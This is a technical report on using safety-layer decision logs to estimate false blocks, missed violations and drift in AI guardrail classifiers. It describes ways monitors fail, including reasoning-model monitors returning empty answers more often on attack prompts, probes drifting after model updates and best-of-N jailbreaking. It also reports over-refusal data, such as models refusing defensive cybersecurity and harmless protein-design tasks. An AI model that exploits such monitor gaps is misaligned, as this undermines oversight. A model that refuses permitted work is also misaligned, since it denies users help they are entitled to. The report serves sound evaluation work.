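# Using safety-layer decision logs to measure false blocks, missed violations and drift

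## What a safety layer decides, what it logs and how it errs

A safety layer is the set of classifiers and rules that an AI service uses to decide what happens to each request to a model and each reply from it. Its main components are guardrail classifiers, also called monitors, which are models that score how likely a text is to violate the provider's written policy. The policy typically forbids things like help with weapons or malware. Depending on the score, the layer allows the request, blocks it, sends it to a weaker model or passes it on for further review.

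Each of these decisions leaves an entry in a decision log, which stores scores, thresholds, verdicts and actions. Providers need the log to run the service, but an engineer or an outside auditor can also use it to estimate how much harmless use the layer blocks, how many violations it lets through, and whether either figure is changing. These estimates also require someone to judge a sample of blocked and allowed requests against the policy.

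### One request from arrival to reply

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. A cheap classifier reads the request and returns a score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider has set the threshold for this classifier at 0.30, so the request goes to a costlier classifier. Passing a case on like this is called escalation, and the arrangement of cheap and costly classifiers is a cascade. The log now holds an identifier for the request, the time, the score, the threshold and the verdict "escalate". The second classifier returns 0.15 against a threshold of 0.80, and a second entry records those two numbers with the verdict "allow". The model writes its answer, another classifier scores the answer at 0.06, and the teacher gets a paragraph about chloramine gas. The last entry gives the final action: allow. (The scores are illustrative.)

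If the second score had been 0.85, the provider would have had several options. It could have refused outright or stopped the reply partway, since some classifiers, including those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), score the text while the model is still writing it. It could have used a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, does this for biology by sending flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is weaker in that field (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Opus 5 also has a fallback, but its users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*). The provider could also have brought in a person. In the coding agent Claude Code, a classifier denies single actions,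 and the system turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

Error rates depend heavily on where on this path you measure them. In the Claude Code system, the fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the whole pipeline blocked only 0.4%. The first filter's false alarms did users little harm, because a flag at that stage only triggers a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this as a reason for building cascades, since many more false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that escalates requests than in one that refuses them. From here on, a request counts as blocked if the layer refuses it, cuts off its reply or reroutes it, and as allowed otherwise, however many classifiers flagged it.

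Some records contain more than scores and verdicts. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess its own conversation after each response. Claude records the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused and a one-sentence reason. This record makes later review easier, but it can be wrong, like any other classifier's verdict.

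### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the written policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) define an error as a verdict that conflicts with the policy of whoever deploys the classifier. They point out that an "allow" is wrong only if it lets a violation through, and a "block" only if it stops something harmless. That gives four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong.

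In this invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 violate its policy. The prevalence, or share of traffic that violates the policy, is 0.1%. The safety layer blocks 1,500 of the requests. The example assumes that someone has judged every request correctly, which never happens in practice.

| | Violates the policy | Permitted by the policy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
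| Blocked | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Allowed | 200 | 998,300 | 998,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from the table.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Block rate | Share of all requests that the layer blocks | 1,500 / 1,000,000 | 0.15% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of permitted requests that the layer blocks | 700 / 999,000 | 0.070% |
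| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of violating requests that the layer allows | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Precision | Share of blocked requests that violate the policy | 800 / 1,500 | 53% |
| False omission rate | Share of allowed requests that violate the policy | 200 / 998,500 | 0.02% |

Precision and the false omission rate are the practical starting point because their denominators are the numbers of blocked and allowed requests, which the log records. Anybody with access can sample both groups and label the samples. FPR and FNR are harder to measure directly because their denominators are the numbers of non-violating and violating requests, and the log doesn't show which requests violate. If the false omission rate in the allowed sample is 0.02%, then 998,500 allowed requests contain about 200 violations. With the 800 violations among the blocked requests, the total is about 1,000, so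 the FNR is about 20%.

Providers sometimes deliberately block a range of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones. Reviewers need to decide in advance how to count these blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked for this reason, and it counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives even though the classifier worked as intended. Likewise, in this report, blocking a request that the written policy permits counts as over-refusal, even if the block was deliberate. A reviewer who judged such requests against the classifier's own, broader rules would call the blocks correct and arrive at a much lower FPR.

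### Why nearly half the blocks are wrong

Of the layer's 1,500 blocks, 700 are mistakes, even though its FPR is only 0.070% and it allows about 1,426 permitted requests for each one it blocks. Permitted requests outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on permitted requests produces about as many blocks as an 80% catch rate on violating ones.

Writing π for the prevalence, the relation is:

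precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

With the numbers above, the two terms in the denominator are 0.0008 and 0.0007, so precision is 53%. With the same FPR and FNR, precision would rise to 99% if 10% of requests violated the policy and fall to about 10% if 0.01% did. In the second case, the classifier would make 80 correct blocks a day and about 700 wrong ones. To reach 90% precision at the original prevalence without missing more violations, the provider would have to cut the FPR from 0.070% to about 0.009%.

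People tend to neglect this arithmetic, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In computer security, the argument dates back at least to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to detect attacks. Monitors for language models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports an extreme case of low precision. In an audit of word-list flags in chatbot logs, only 1.3% of the flags in the hate category were correct, probably partly because the word list was crude and partly because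 hate was rare.

Benchmark precision figures are suspect for the same reason, since many test sets contain far more violations than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors meant to predict unethical behaviour by a model, corrects for this by restating precision at 8% prevalence. That is more realistic than an even split, but still eighty times the prevalence in the running example.

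### What an unlabelled log can show

Without labels, an analyst has the bottom-right corner of the first table and the two totals above it: 1,000,000 requests, 1,500 blocked, 998,500 allowed. That is enough for the block rate and nothing else. In symbols,

block rate = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR

which is one equation with three unknowns. Many different services fit it. Imagine a second one that also blocks 1,500 of 1,000,000 requests, but where 10,000 requests violate the policy and the layer catches 1,450 of them, wrongly blocking only 50 others. Its precision is 97% and its FPR is 0.005%, both far better than in the running example. It also misses 8,550 violations a day, an FNR of 85.5%. On a chart of daily block rates the two services look identical.

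If violations are rare, the false positive rate (FPR) cannot be much above the 0.15% block rate, because false blocks cannot outnumber blocks. The block rate doesn't limit misses in the same way. Sandoval and Topcu point out that, in monitoring, harm the classifier misses is counted as passed traffic and doesn't change the block count. As a result, a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, which may take days or weeks in live safety systems (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*).

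### Why test scores do not settle it

Providers measure FPR and FNR on labeled prompts before launch, but the evidence suggests that these rates often do not carry over to live traffic.

The most direct test comes from *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which studied detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) in a model's internal activity. The paper set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts from a curated instruction set, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the false positive rate back to around 5%, but on Llama 2 the average share of attacks caught across twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.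 The four models are small and old, and the attacks were published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so the exact figures may not apply to current services. The problem is general, though, because a threshold fixes the false positive rate only for the kind of prompts used to set it.

Miss rates can also differ between synthetic tests and real use. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude Code classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour, so the gap is not due only to the difference between synthetic and real cases. The 17% figure also represents just nine misses, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

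Test sets are also too small to measure errors this rare. Anthropic developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and it produced no false positives on a test of hundreds of synthetic prompts. After deployment, it wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. The test result was not strong evidence of a negligible FPR, because zero errors on, say, 300 harmless prompts is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 1%. In the running example, an FPR of 1% would mean nearly 10,000 wrong blocks a day instead of 700.

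### Four things that can drift

Even a correct measurement of error rates goes out of date because of drift, which is any change over time that alters the true or measured rates. Drift can start in the traffic, the classifier, the written policy or the labels.

Traffic drifts when people ask different things. The nuclear classifier's traffic came to include a lot of news discussion that its test prompts had not covered. Harmless requests that resemble violations raise the FPR. A change in prevalence alone changes precision but not FPR or FNR, as the calculation above showed, so a fall in precision does not by itself mean that the classifier has got worse.

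A classifier's error rate can drift even when the classifier itself hasn't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the model they guard. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and replaced the underlying model with an updated one. The false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled in ten of 18 cases, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst, and fell by half or more in one. AUROC, which measures only how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, barely changed. Logs can also hide missing answers. In Leong's tests of reasoning models as monitors, three models limited to 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. Software that reads an empty answer as a default score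 will log it as an ordinary verdict.

A policy change can turn correct verdicts into errors, and errors into correct verdicts. If the provider in the running example permits a topic that accounts for 300 of the 800 correct blocks, those 300 become false blocks. Precision then falls from 53% to 33% with the same traffic and scores, and stays there until the classifier is retrained. The rules and the classifier often change together. For Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted biology content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Someone who saw only the block rate could mistake a drop like that for a classifier failure.

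Finally, labels depend on how the labeller, the person or language model that judges the sampled requests, interprets the policy. The labeller may change or become stricter while everything else stays the same. If a new labeller decides that 100 of the 700 false blocks were violations, measured precision rises from 53% to 60% even though the layer's decisions have not changed. Disagreement on this scale is common. The language model that Sandoval and Topcu used as a judge gave the same label as human annotators on about 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another.

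Changes in the policy or the labels are particularly hard to notice because the requests may look the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a change in how common each class of input is from a change in the right answer for the same input. Reweighting old labels can correct for the first kind of change, with some drawbacks. The inputs provide no information for correcting the second kind, so someone has to label new cases.

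## What the decision log must record

An analyst can study only what the service stored when it made each decision. A provider can rarely reconstruct a missing threshold or version number months later, and nobody can label a request whose text is gone. The people who will audit the safety layer therefore need to help decide what the log records before logging begins.

### One complete record

The table below shows a full record for the chemistry teacher's question about bleach and ammonia, with the entries from all three classifiers joined under one request key. The values are illustrative.

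| Field | Teacher's request | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request, conversation and account keys | r-88213, c-5170, a-0946 | Joining the stages of one decision; counting affected conversations or people |
| Time | 18 Nov 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Matching a change in rates to a release or a news event |
| Raw score at each stage | 0.41, 0.15, 0.06 | Working out what another threshold would have done |
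| Threshold at each stage | 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | Checking that the verdict followed from the score |
| Status of each check | scored, scored, scored | Telling a low score from a failed check |
| Classifier versions | screen-14, review-6, reply-9 | Tracing a change to a new classifier |
| Policy version | policy-7 | Judging the verdict by the rules of the day |
| Guarded model version | chat-31 | Tracing a change to a model update |
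| Customer settings | standard | Separating customers who face different rules |
| Category | chemical weapons | Measuring error rates for each kind of harm |
| Verdicts and final action | escalate, allow, allow; allowed | Telling blocks from flags that only triggered a second check |
| Inclusion probability | 0.01 | Scaling the labelled sample up to all traffic |
| Text deletion date | 18 Dec 2026 | Knowing how long anyone can still label the request |

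The log must record raw scores, which are easy to leave out because the service needs only the verdicts. If the log records only verdicts, the teacher's request, which scored 0.15, and another that scored 0.79 both appear as "allow", and nobody can work out how many more requests a threshold of 0.70 would have blocked.

Every record should include the thresholds and settings that applied to the decision. A configuration file isn't enough, because engineers overwrite it and two customers can face different rules on the same day. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, offers approved security professionals three tiers of access with classifiers that block less. The safety layer may then be right to block one customer's malware question and to allow the same question from another. An analyst who can't see the settings would count one of those decisions as an error.

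The log must record the guarded model's version, even when the classifier hasn't changed. Updates to the underlying model disrupted Shire and Kim's frozen probes, and a log with only the classifier's version would not show those updates.

The inclusion probability is the chance that a request enters the labelled sample. Suppose the service in the running example samples all 1,500 blocked requests and 1% of the 998,500 allowed ones. The sample then contains 1,500 blocked and about 9,985 allowed requests, so blocked requests make up about 13% of the sample but 0.15% of traffic. An analyst can correct for this by weighting the requests, but needs each request's inclusion probability to do so.

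### What a cascade leaves unscored

Most requests in a cascade never reach the costlier classifier. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. First, a linear probe screens all traffic while the model writes, at almost no cost, because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange (the prompt and the reply so far) goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two scores:

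final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits, the raw values before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. In a month-long trial that began on 1 December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic.

At that rate, the service in the running example would have two scores for 55,000 requests a day and only a probe score for the other 945,000. This limits later analysis in several ways.

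A single "score" column would hold probe scores for most requests and weighted sums for the rest. The two are not directly comparable, so a chart of the column would shift whenever the escalation rate changed.

The analyst can also test only increases to the probe's threshold. Every request that a higher threshold would escalate already has both scores in the log, so the analyst can use old records to find which blocks would disappear. A lower threshold would escalate additional requests that have no second score, and the log can't show how the second classifier would have scored them.

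The right remedy for a missed violation depends on which stage cleared it. Of the 200 violations a day that the example service allows, the probe may have cleared some without sending them to the second stage, and the second stage may have cleared the others. Lowering the probe threshold could help only with the first group. Once someone has labelled a sample of allowed requests, the stage records show what share of the misses falls in each group.

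A provider can fill part of the gap by running the second classifier in the background on a random sample of exchanges that the probe did not escalate. Sampling 0.5% of them would add about 4,700 calls a day to the existing 55,000. For each extra score, the log needs to record the exchange's inclusion probability and the fact that the score did not affect the action.

The log should also keep the component scores next to the weighted sum. For example, an exchange with a probe score of 2.0 and a classifier score of −1.0 has the same final score, 0.65, as one with scores of 0.2 and 1.2. But the two component scores differ by 3.0 in the first exchange and only 1.0 in the second. An analyst can also use the component scores to recalculate old decisions if the provider later changes the weights.

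Scores change as the reply grows, and the final score can be lower than an earlier peak, so the log must record the highest score and its position in the text. For a blocked reply, the log must also record where the layer cut it off, because a labeller will see only the text before that point and may find nothing harmful in it.

### Failed checks and default scores

A blank second score is normal in a cascade, so blanks caused by failures are easy to overlook. The three monitors that returned no valid scores in Leong's 16-token test were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-pro. All three are reasoning models, which use part of their token allowance for hidden reasoning before they answer. If they run out of tokens first, they return an empty answer, and the software may fill in a default.

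At somewhat higher limits, whether the check fails depends more on the prompt. Leong estimates that o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of simple harmless prompts, and 117 tokens for half of harmful prompts with an attack string attached. At a limit between those two figures, the monitor would score most of the harmless prompts and fail on most of the attacks. The comparison covers only o3 and doesn't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of prompt length or the attack string, and newer models may need different limits. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that failures are random. An analyst who drops failed checks may drop violations more often than harmless requests.

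The damage a default score does depends on its value. Suppose that 2% of the example service's 55,000 daily second-stage calls (1,100) fail and that every block depends on the second stage. If the software records each failure as zero and allows the request, and failures are random, about 16 of the 800 violations that the layer used to catch get through. The false negative rate rises from 20% to 21.6%. If failures mostly affect violations, the rise could be far larger. If the software records the maximum score and blocks the request, the layer makes about 1,070 extra blocks, nearly all of them wrong, and precision falls from 53% to about 31%. In both cases, the failures would look like ordinary scores in the log.

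The log should give a failed check its own code and leave the score blank unless the check produced one. At a minimum, the codes should distinguish "scored", "not called", "timed out", "empty answer" and "unreadable answer". Leong likewise recommends treating empty answers as failures, not as safe abstentions. The log should also record the token limit and what the layer did next, since some services allow a request when a check fails and others block it.

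### Requests, conversations and accounts

Cunningham and colleagues define their system's flag rate as the proportion of queries refused. Engineers naturally count queries, but a user is more likely to care whether a conversation could continue. Suppose the example service's million requests come from 200,000 conversations, and the 700 false blocks fall in 350 of them. The false positive rate (FPR) per request is still 0.070%, while about 0.18% of conversations contain a wrong block. These two rates can't be compared with each other because one counts requests and the other counts conversations.

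The measured per-request false positive rate also depends on what the product does after a block, so a provider can change the rate without changing any classifier. Suppose a user has twenty harmless questions and the third is falsely blocked. If the product ends the conversation there, the log records one false block and the other seventeen questions are never sent. If the product lets the user continue, they may rephrase the question five times and be blocked each time. The log then records six false blocks, although the classifier has misjudged the same single topic.

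Counting misses per attack instead of per request can reverse the result. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker slightly rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets through. If the layer blocks 299 of 300 variations and allows one that gets a harmful answer, it has missed 0.3% of the requests but failed to stop the attack.

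The log should therefore hold all three keys, and any published rate should state its unit. The keys can be pseudonyms, which let an analyst group requests without learning whose they are, but they must stay the same throughout the study period. They also matter for calculating uncertainty, because several blocks in one conversation are usually about the same thing, so 700 blocks in 350 conversations carry less information than 700 unrelated ones.

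### What providers keep and what zero retention removes

The text of requests and replies is the hardest part of the record to keep because it can contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets, but labellers need it. Providers mostly handle this conflict by limiting how long they keep the text, with much longer limits for flagged text.

Anthropic normally keeps text sent through its API for up to 30 days, with exceptions for law, policy enforcement and special agreements (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). If its classifiers flag a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to flagged consumer chats (*How long do you store my data?*). OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, replies and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by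 default.

An auditor who arrives three months after the period in question may still find much of the flagged text, but most unflagged API text will be gone. The auditor could then estimate precision but not the false omission rate, and therefore not the false negative rate. To avoid this, the provider has to sample allowed requests, and either label the sample or arrange to keep it, within the 30 days before the text is deleted.

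Zero-retention contracts remove even that window. Anthropic does not store inputs or outputs from customers with these contracts, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, but it still keeps its safety classifiers' results. OpenAI excludes these customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs, except for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If these customers sent a fifth of the example service's traffic, 200,000 requests a day would have no text to label. Error rates measured on the other 800,000 might not apply to them, because demand for zero retention comes largely from regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, whose requests may differ from other customers'.

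Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for certain advanced models. This seems to conflict with the 30-day limit above, but the page also covers zero-retention arrangements, so the two statements may apply to different customers. An auditor should ask which retention setting applied to each part of the traffic.

Anthropic has moved towards retaining more data from its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and five others for which it keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Some eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a longer-term option to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated systems examine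 a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar arrangement in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert.

These designs protect confidentiality better than ordinary retention, but they make it harder to measure errors across the whole service because many separate customers hold the text, and each would have to cooperate with an audit. Reviewing flags also shows only which flags were wrong, not which violations were missed. OpenAI's Private Retention option is more promising here because it may let the company keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. An automated labeller could use that sample to estimate missed violations, provided OpenAI records how it draws it.

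Access rules can also keep people from reviewing text that has been stored. Under the 30-day policy, Anthropic employees cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. If flags were the only grounds for access, no person could check a random sample of allowed requests, so a provider that wants to measure missed violations needs to permit access for random sampling too.

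### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act's logging duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it has a safety layer.

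The duty isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product rules in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the wording of Article 12.

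Once the rules apply, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise (Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal). That is much longer than 30 days. But Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems it mentions neither thresholds nor inclusion probabilities, so a log might satisfy the law and still be useless for estimating error rates. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order operators under its supervision to retain the data it needs to assess compliance. This could help in an investigation but does not replace a good log.

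### How much text to store

A provider with a free choice has three main options. The table applies them to the running example.

| | Text of all requests | All blocked text and a random 1% of allowed text | Scores without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests stored with text per day | 1,000,000 | about 11,500 | 0 |
| Missed violations among them | 200 | about 2 | 0 |
| Precision and FPR | Measurable | Measurable | Not measurable |
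| False negative rate | Measurable | Measurable, but slowly | Not measurable |
| Testing a new classifier on old requests | All traffic | The sample only | Impossible |
| Tracing misuse across an account | Full text | Scores and scattered text | Scores only |

The random sample looks like the best default for measuring error rates. It exposes about 1% of the text, and labellers could not read a million requests a day anyway. However, missed violations are rare, so 30 days of sampling would yield only about 60. Full storage is mainly useful for finding misuse spread over many requests, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its 30-day rule.

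A log that keeps scores but not text can be used to calculate block rates, failure counts and the effects of some threshold changes, but not to check whether any decision was right. A provider could improve on this by having a language model label a random sample before the service discards the text, then keeping the label, the labeller's version and the inclusion probability. But nobody could check those labels later or redo them after a policy change.

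Any sample should be drawn as requests arrive. Consumers can delete their chats, and those who have broken the policy may be more likely to do so, which can bias a sample drawn later. If the text of a sampled request is deleted before anyone labels it, the record should read "text deleted", and the analyst should report the number of these records rather than replace them with other requests.

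## Measuring over-refusal from blocked requests

Blocked requests are easier to audit than allowed ones. There are few of them, providers tend to keep their text longer, and a random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate both precision and the false positive rate (FPR).

### From 300 labels to an error rate

The auditor draws a random sample of blocked requests from the period under study, and a labeller judges each one against the written policy that applied at the time. The share of sampled requests that violate the policy estimates precision. Multiplying the remaining share by the total number of blocks estimates the number of wrong blocks, and dividing this estimate by the number of requests the policy permits gives the false positive rate (FPR).

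The service in the running example blocks 1,500 requests a day. Suppose a labeller reads 300 of these and finds that the policy permits 140 of them. The estimated share of wrong blocks is 140/300, or 47%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.467 × 0.533 / 300) = 0.056

or about 6 percentage points. That makes about 700 ± 85 wrong blocks a day. Dividing by 999,000 permitted requests gives an FPR of 0.070%, with a range from 0.062% to 0.079%.

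A real auditor doesn't know the number of permitted requests but can use the total number of requests instead. Dividing by all 1,000,000 requests gives 0.0700% instead of 0.0701%, and even if 10,000 requests violated the policy, the correct rate would be only 0.0707%. This approximation fails only where violations are common, for example among accounts already under investigation.

The margin of ±85 is for a sample drawn from a long run of similar days. For one particular day it would be about ±76, because the labeller has read a fifth of that day's blocks.

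Meta measures the accuracy of its post removals in the same way. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers label samples of removed content in several languages, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and the company reports a 95% range. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts precision on Facebook at around 91% in the first half of 2026, so about one removal in eleven was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much smaller because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. If a provider publishes only wrong removals as a share of all content, readers mostly learn how rarely it blocks anything.

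### Groups that the average hides

Most users never ask about pathogens or malware, so an overall FPR is a poor measure of how often those who do are wrongly blocked. The table below splits the running example's traffic into three invented customer groups.

| Group | Permitted requests per day | Blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biologists | 2,000 | 140 | 120 | 14% | 6.0% |
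| Security engineers | 5,000 | 300 | 200 | 33% | 4.0% |
| Everyone else | 992,000 | 1,060 | 380 | 64% | 0.038% |
| Total | 999,000 | 1,500 | 700 | 53% | 0.070% |

A biologist who sends 20 requests a day can expect about one wrong block a day. Users outside biology and security who send as many requests would go months between wrong blocks.

A simple random sample of 300 blocks would include only about 28 from biologists, which gives a margin of ±13 points on their share of wrong blocks. Drawing 100 blocks from each group narrows that margin to about ±7 points. The auditor then has to weight the labels, since each sampled biologist's block represents 1.4 blocks and each one from "everyone else" represents 10.6. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate that 63% of blocks are wrong, or about 940 a day instead of 700. Sampling the groups equally also widens the margin on the daily total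 of wrong blocks from about ±85 to about ±104.

The same method works for harm categories, languages and products, but not for all of them at once. Five categories, ten languages, four products and three customer groups make 600 combinations, twice the number of labels. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company estimates precision separately for each kind of harm, multiplies it by the number of removals and adds up the results. Where a subset has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger group. This is reasonable for estimating a total but bad for finding a group with unusual problems. For example, applying the overall error share of 47% to the biologists in the table would give an estimate of 65 wrong blocks instead of 120.

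Calculating the FPR for a group also requires a count of that group's permitted requests. Customer type, language and product are usually available for all traffic, but the harm category may not be. In Anthropic's API, only refusals have a policy category, and some refusals have none (Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*). An auditor could use these categories to estimate the precision of biology blocks, but to estimate the FPR on biology questions, someone would also have to tag a sample of allowed requests by topic.

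It also matters whether a provider means the number of false positives or their rate. *Refusals and fallback* lists biology among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026, while Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the same categories have the lowest false positive rates. Both may be true, but neither implies the other. In the table, biologists have the fewest wrong blocks but the highest FPR.

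Published tests show that differences of this size are realistic, although they measure whole systems or models, not classifiers alone. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from students defending computer networks in a US competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave protein-design tasks to 19 newer models. On tasks involving human proteins with no biosecurity flag, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 91.5% across models. The four Claude models together refused 10.1% of the structure-prediction tasks in this group and 83.6% of the enzyme-design tasks.

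### What a block is wrong relative to

The provider may have intended some of those refusals. Weidener and colleagues call a task benign if its target is a harmless human protein, but Anthropic deliberately withholds Fable 5's help with molecular design, which it considers dual-use (useful for both good and harm). Fable 5 came out after the benchmark's tests, but if one of these tasks were blocked on it, the block could be correct by Anthropic's standard and still count as an error in the benchmark.

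Blocked cybersecurity requests show how much the standard matters. In July 2026, Anthropic published four categories that its Fable 5 classifiers are meant to distinguish. Suppose 500 of the example service's 1,500 daily blocks concern cybersecurity, and a labeller sorts 100 of those blocks into these categories. The counts in the table's last column are invented.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Sampled blocks |
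|---|---|---|---:|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block | 10 |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors | 30 |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | 40 |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis | Allow | 20 |

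The number of wrong blocks now depends on which blocks the auditor counts as wrong. The next table is based on the assumptions that there are 400 wrong blocks a day outside cybersecurity and that 15 of the 30 high-risk requests in the sample came from authorised professionals.

| Requests that count as wrongly blocked | Share of cyber blocks | Wrong blocks per day, all topics | Overall FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
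| Benign only | 20% | 500 | 0.050% |
| Benign and low-risk dual use | 60% | 700 | 0.070% |
| Also authorised high-risk work | 75% | 775 | 0.078% |

The middle row uses the running example's standard, with the policy read as permitting low-risk dual use. A provider could report a drop from 700 to 500 wrong blocks just by switching to the first row's standard. Labellers should record the detailed category so that anyone can recalculate the rate under another standard. Anyone who publishes a rate should include its definition.

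The third row is the hardest to apply. As Anthropic notes, whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, and the text of a request rarely proves either. Campbell and colleagues could treat all their requests as legitimate because the requests came from a sanctioned competition. In ordinary traffic, the best evidence is probably the customer settings in the log, when they record that the provider has verified the user.

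None of the rows cleanly separates classifier errors from deliberate policy. Anthropic attributes even blocks of benign requests mainly to its safety margin, which was much larger for this model than in any earlier launch, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Raw scores can help separate the two causes. Suppose the provider would have chosen a threshold of 0.90 without a margin and lowered it to 0.80 to create one. If 450 of the 700 wrong blocks score between those thresholds, they result from the margin, and the 250 that score higher are classifier errors. The provider can remove the 450 by giving up the margin, at the risk of missing more violations, but needs a better classifier to address the other 250.

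This calculation works only if the margin comes from the threshold. When the provider has trained the classifier on deliberately broad rules, as Anthropic did for biology, harmless requests may get very high scores. The labeller needs both those rules and the public policy, and should record a separate verdict under each.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't distinguish serious wrong blocks from minor ones. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating requests by how much they contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex they are, how much they benefit defenders and how often legitimate users would make them. These ratings can help a provider decide which wrong blocks to fix first, but calculating an FPR from them requires a cut-off.

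### When the reply never existed

If the layer blocks a request before the model answers, the labeller can judge only the request. Many requests that sound dangerous would have received harmless replies.

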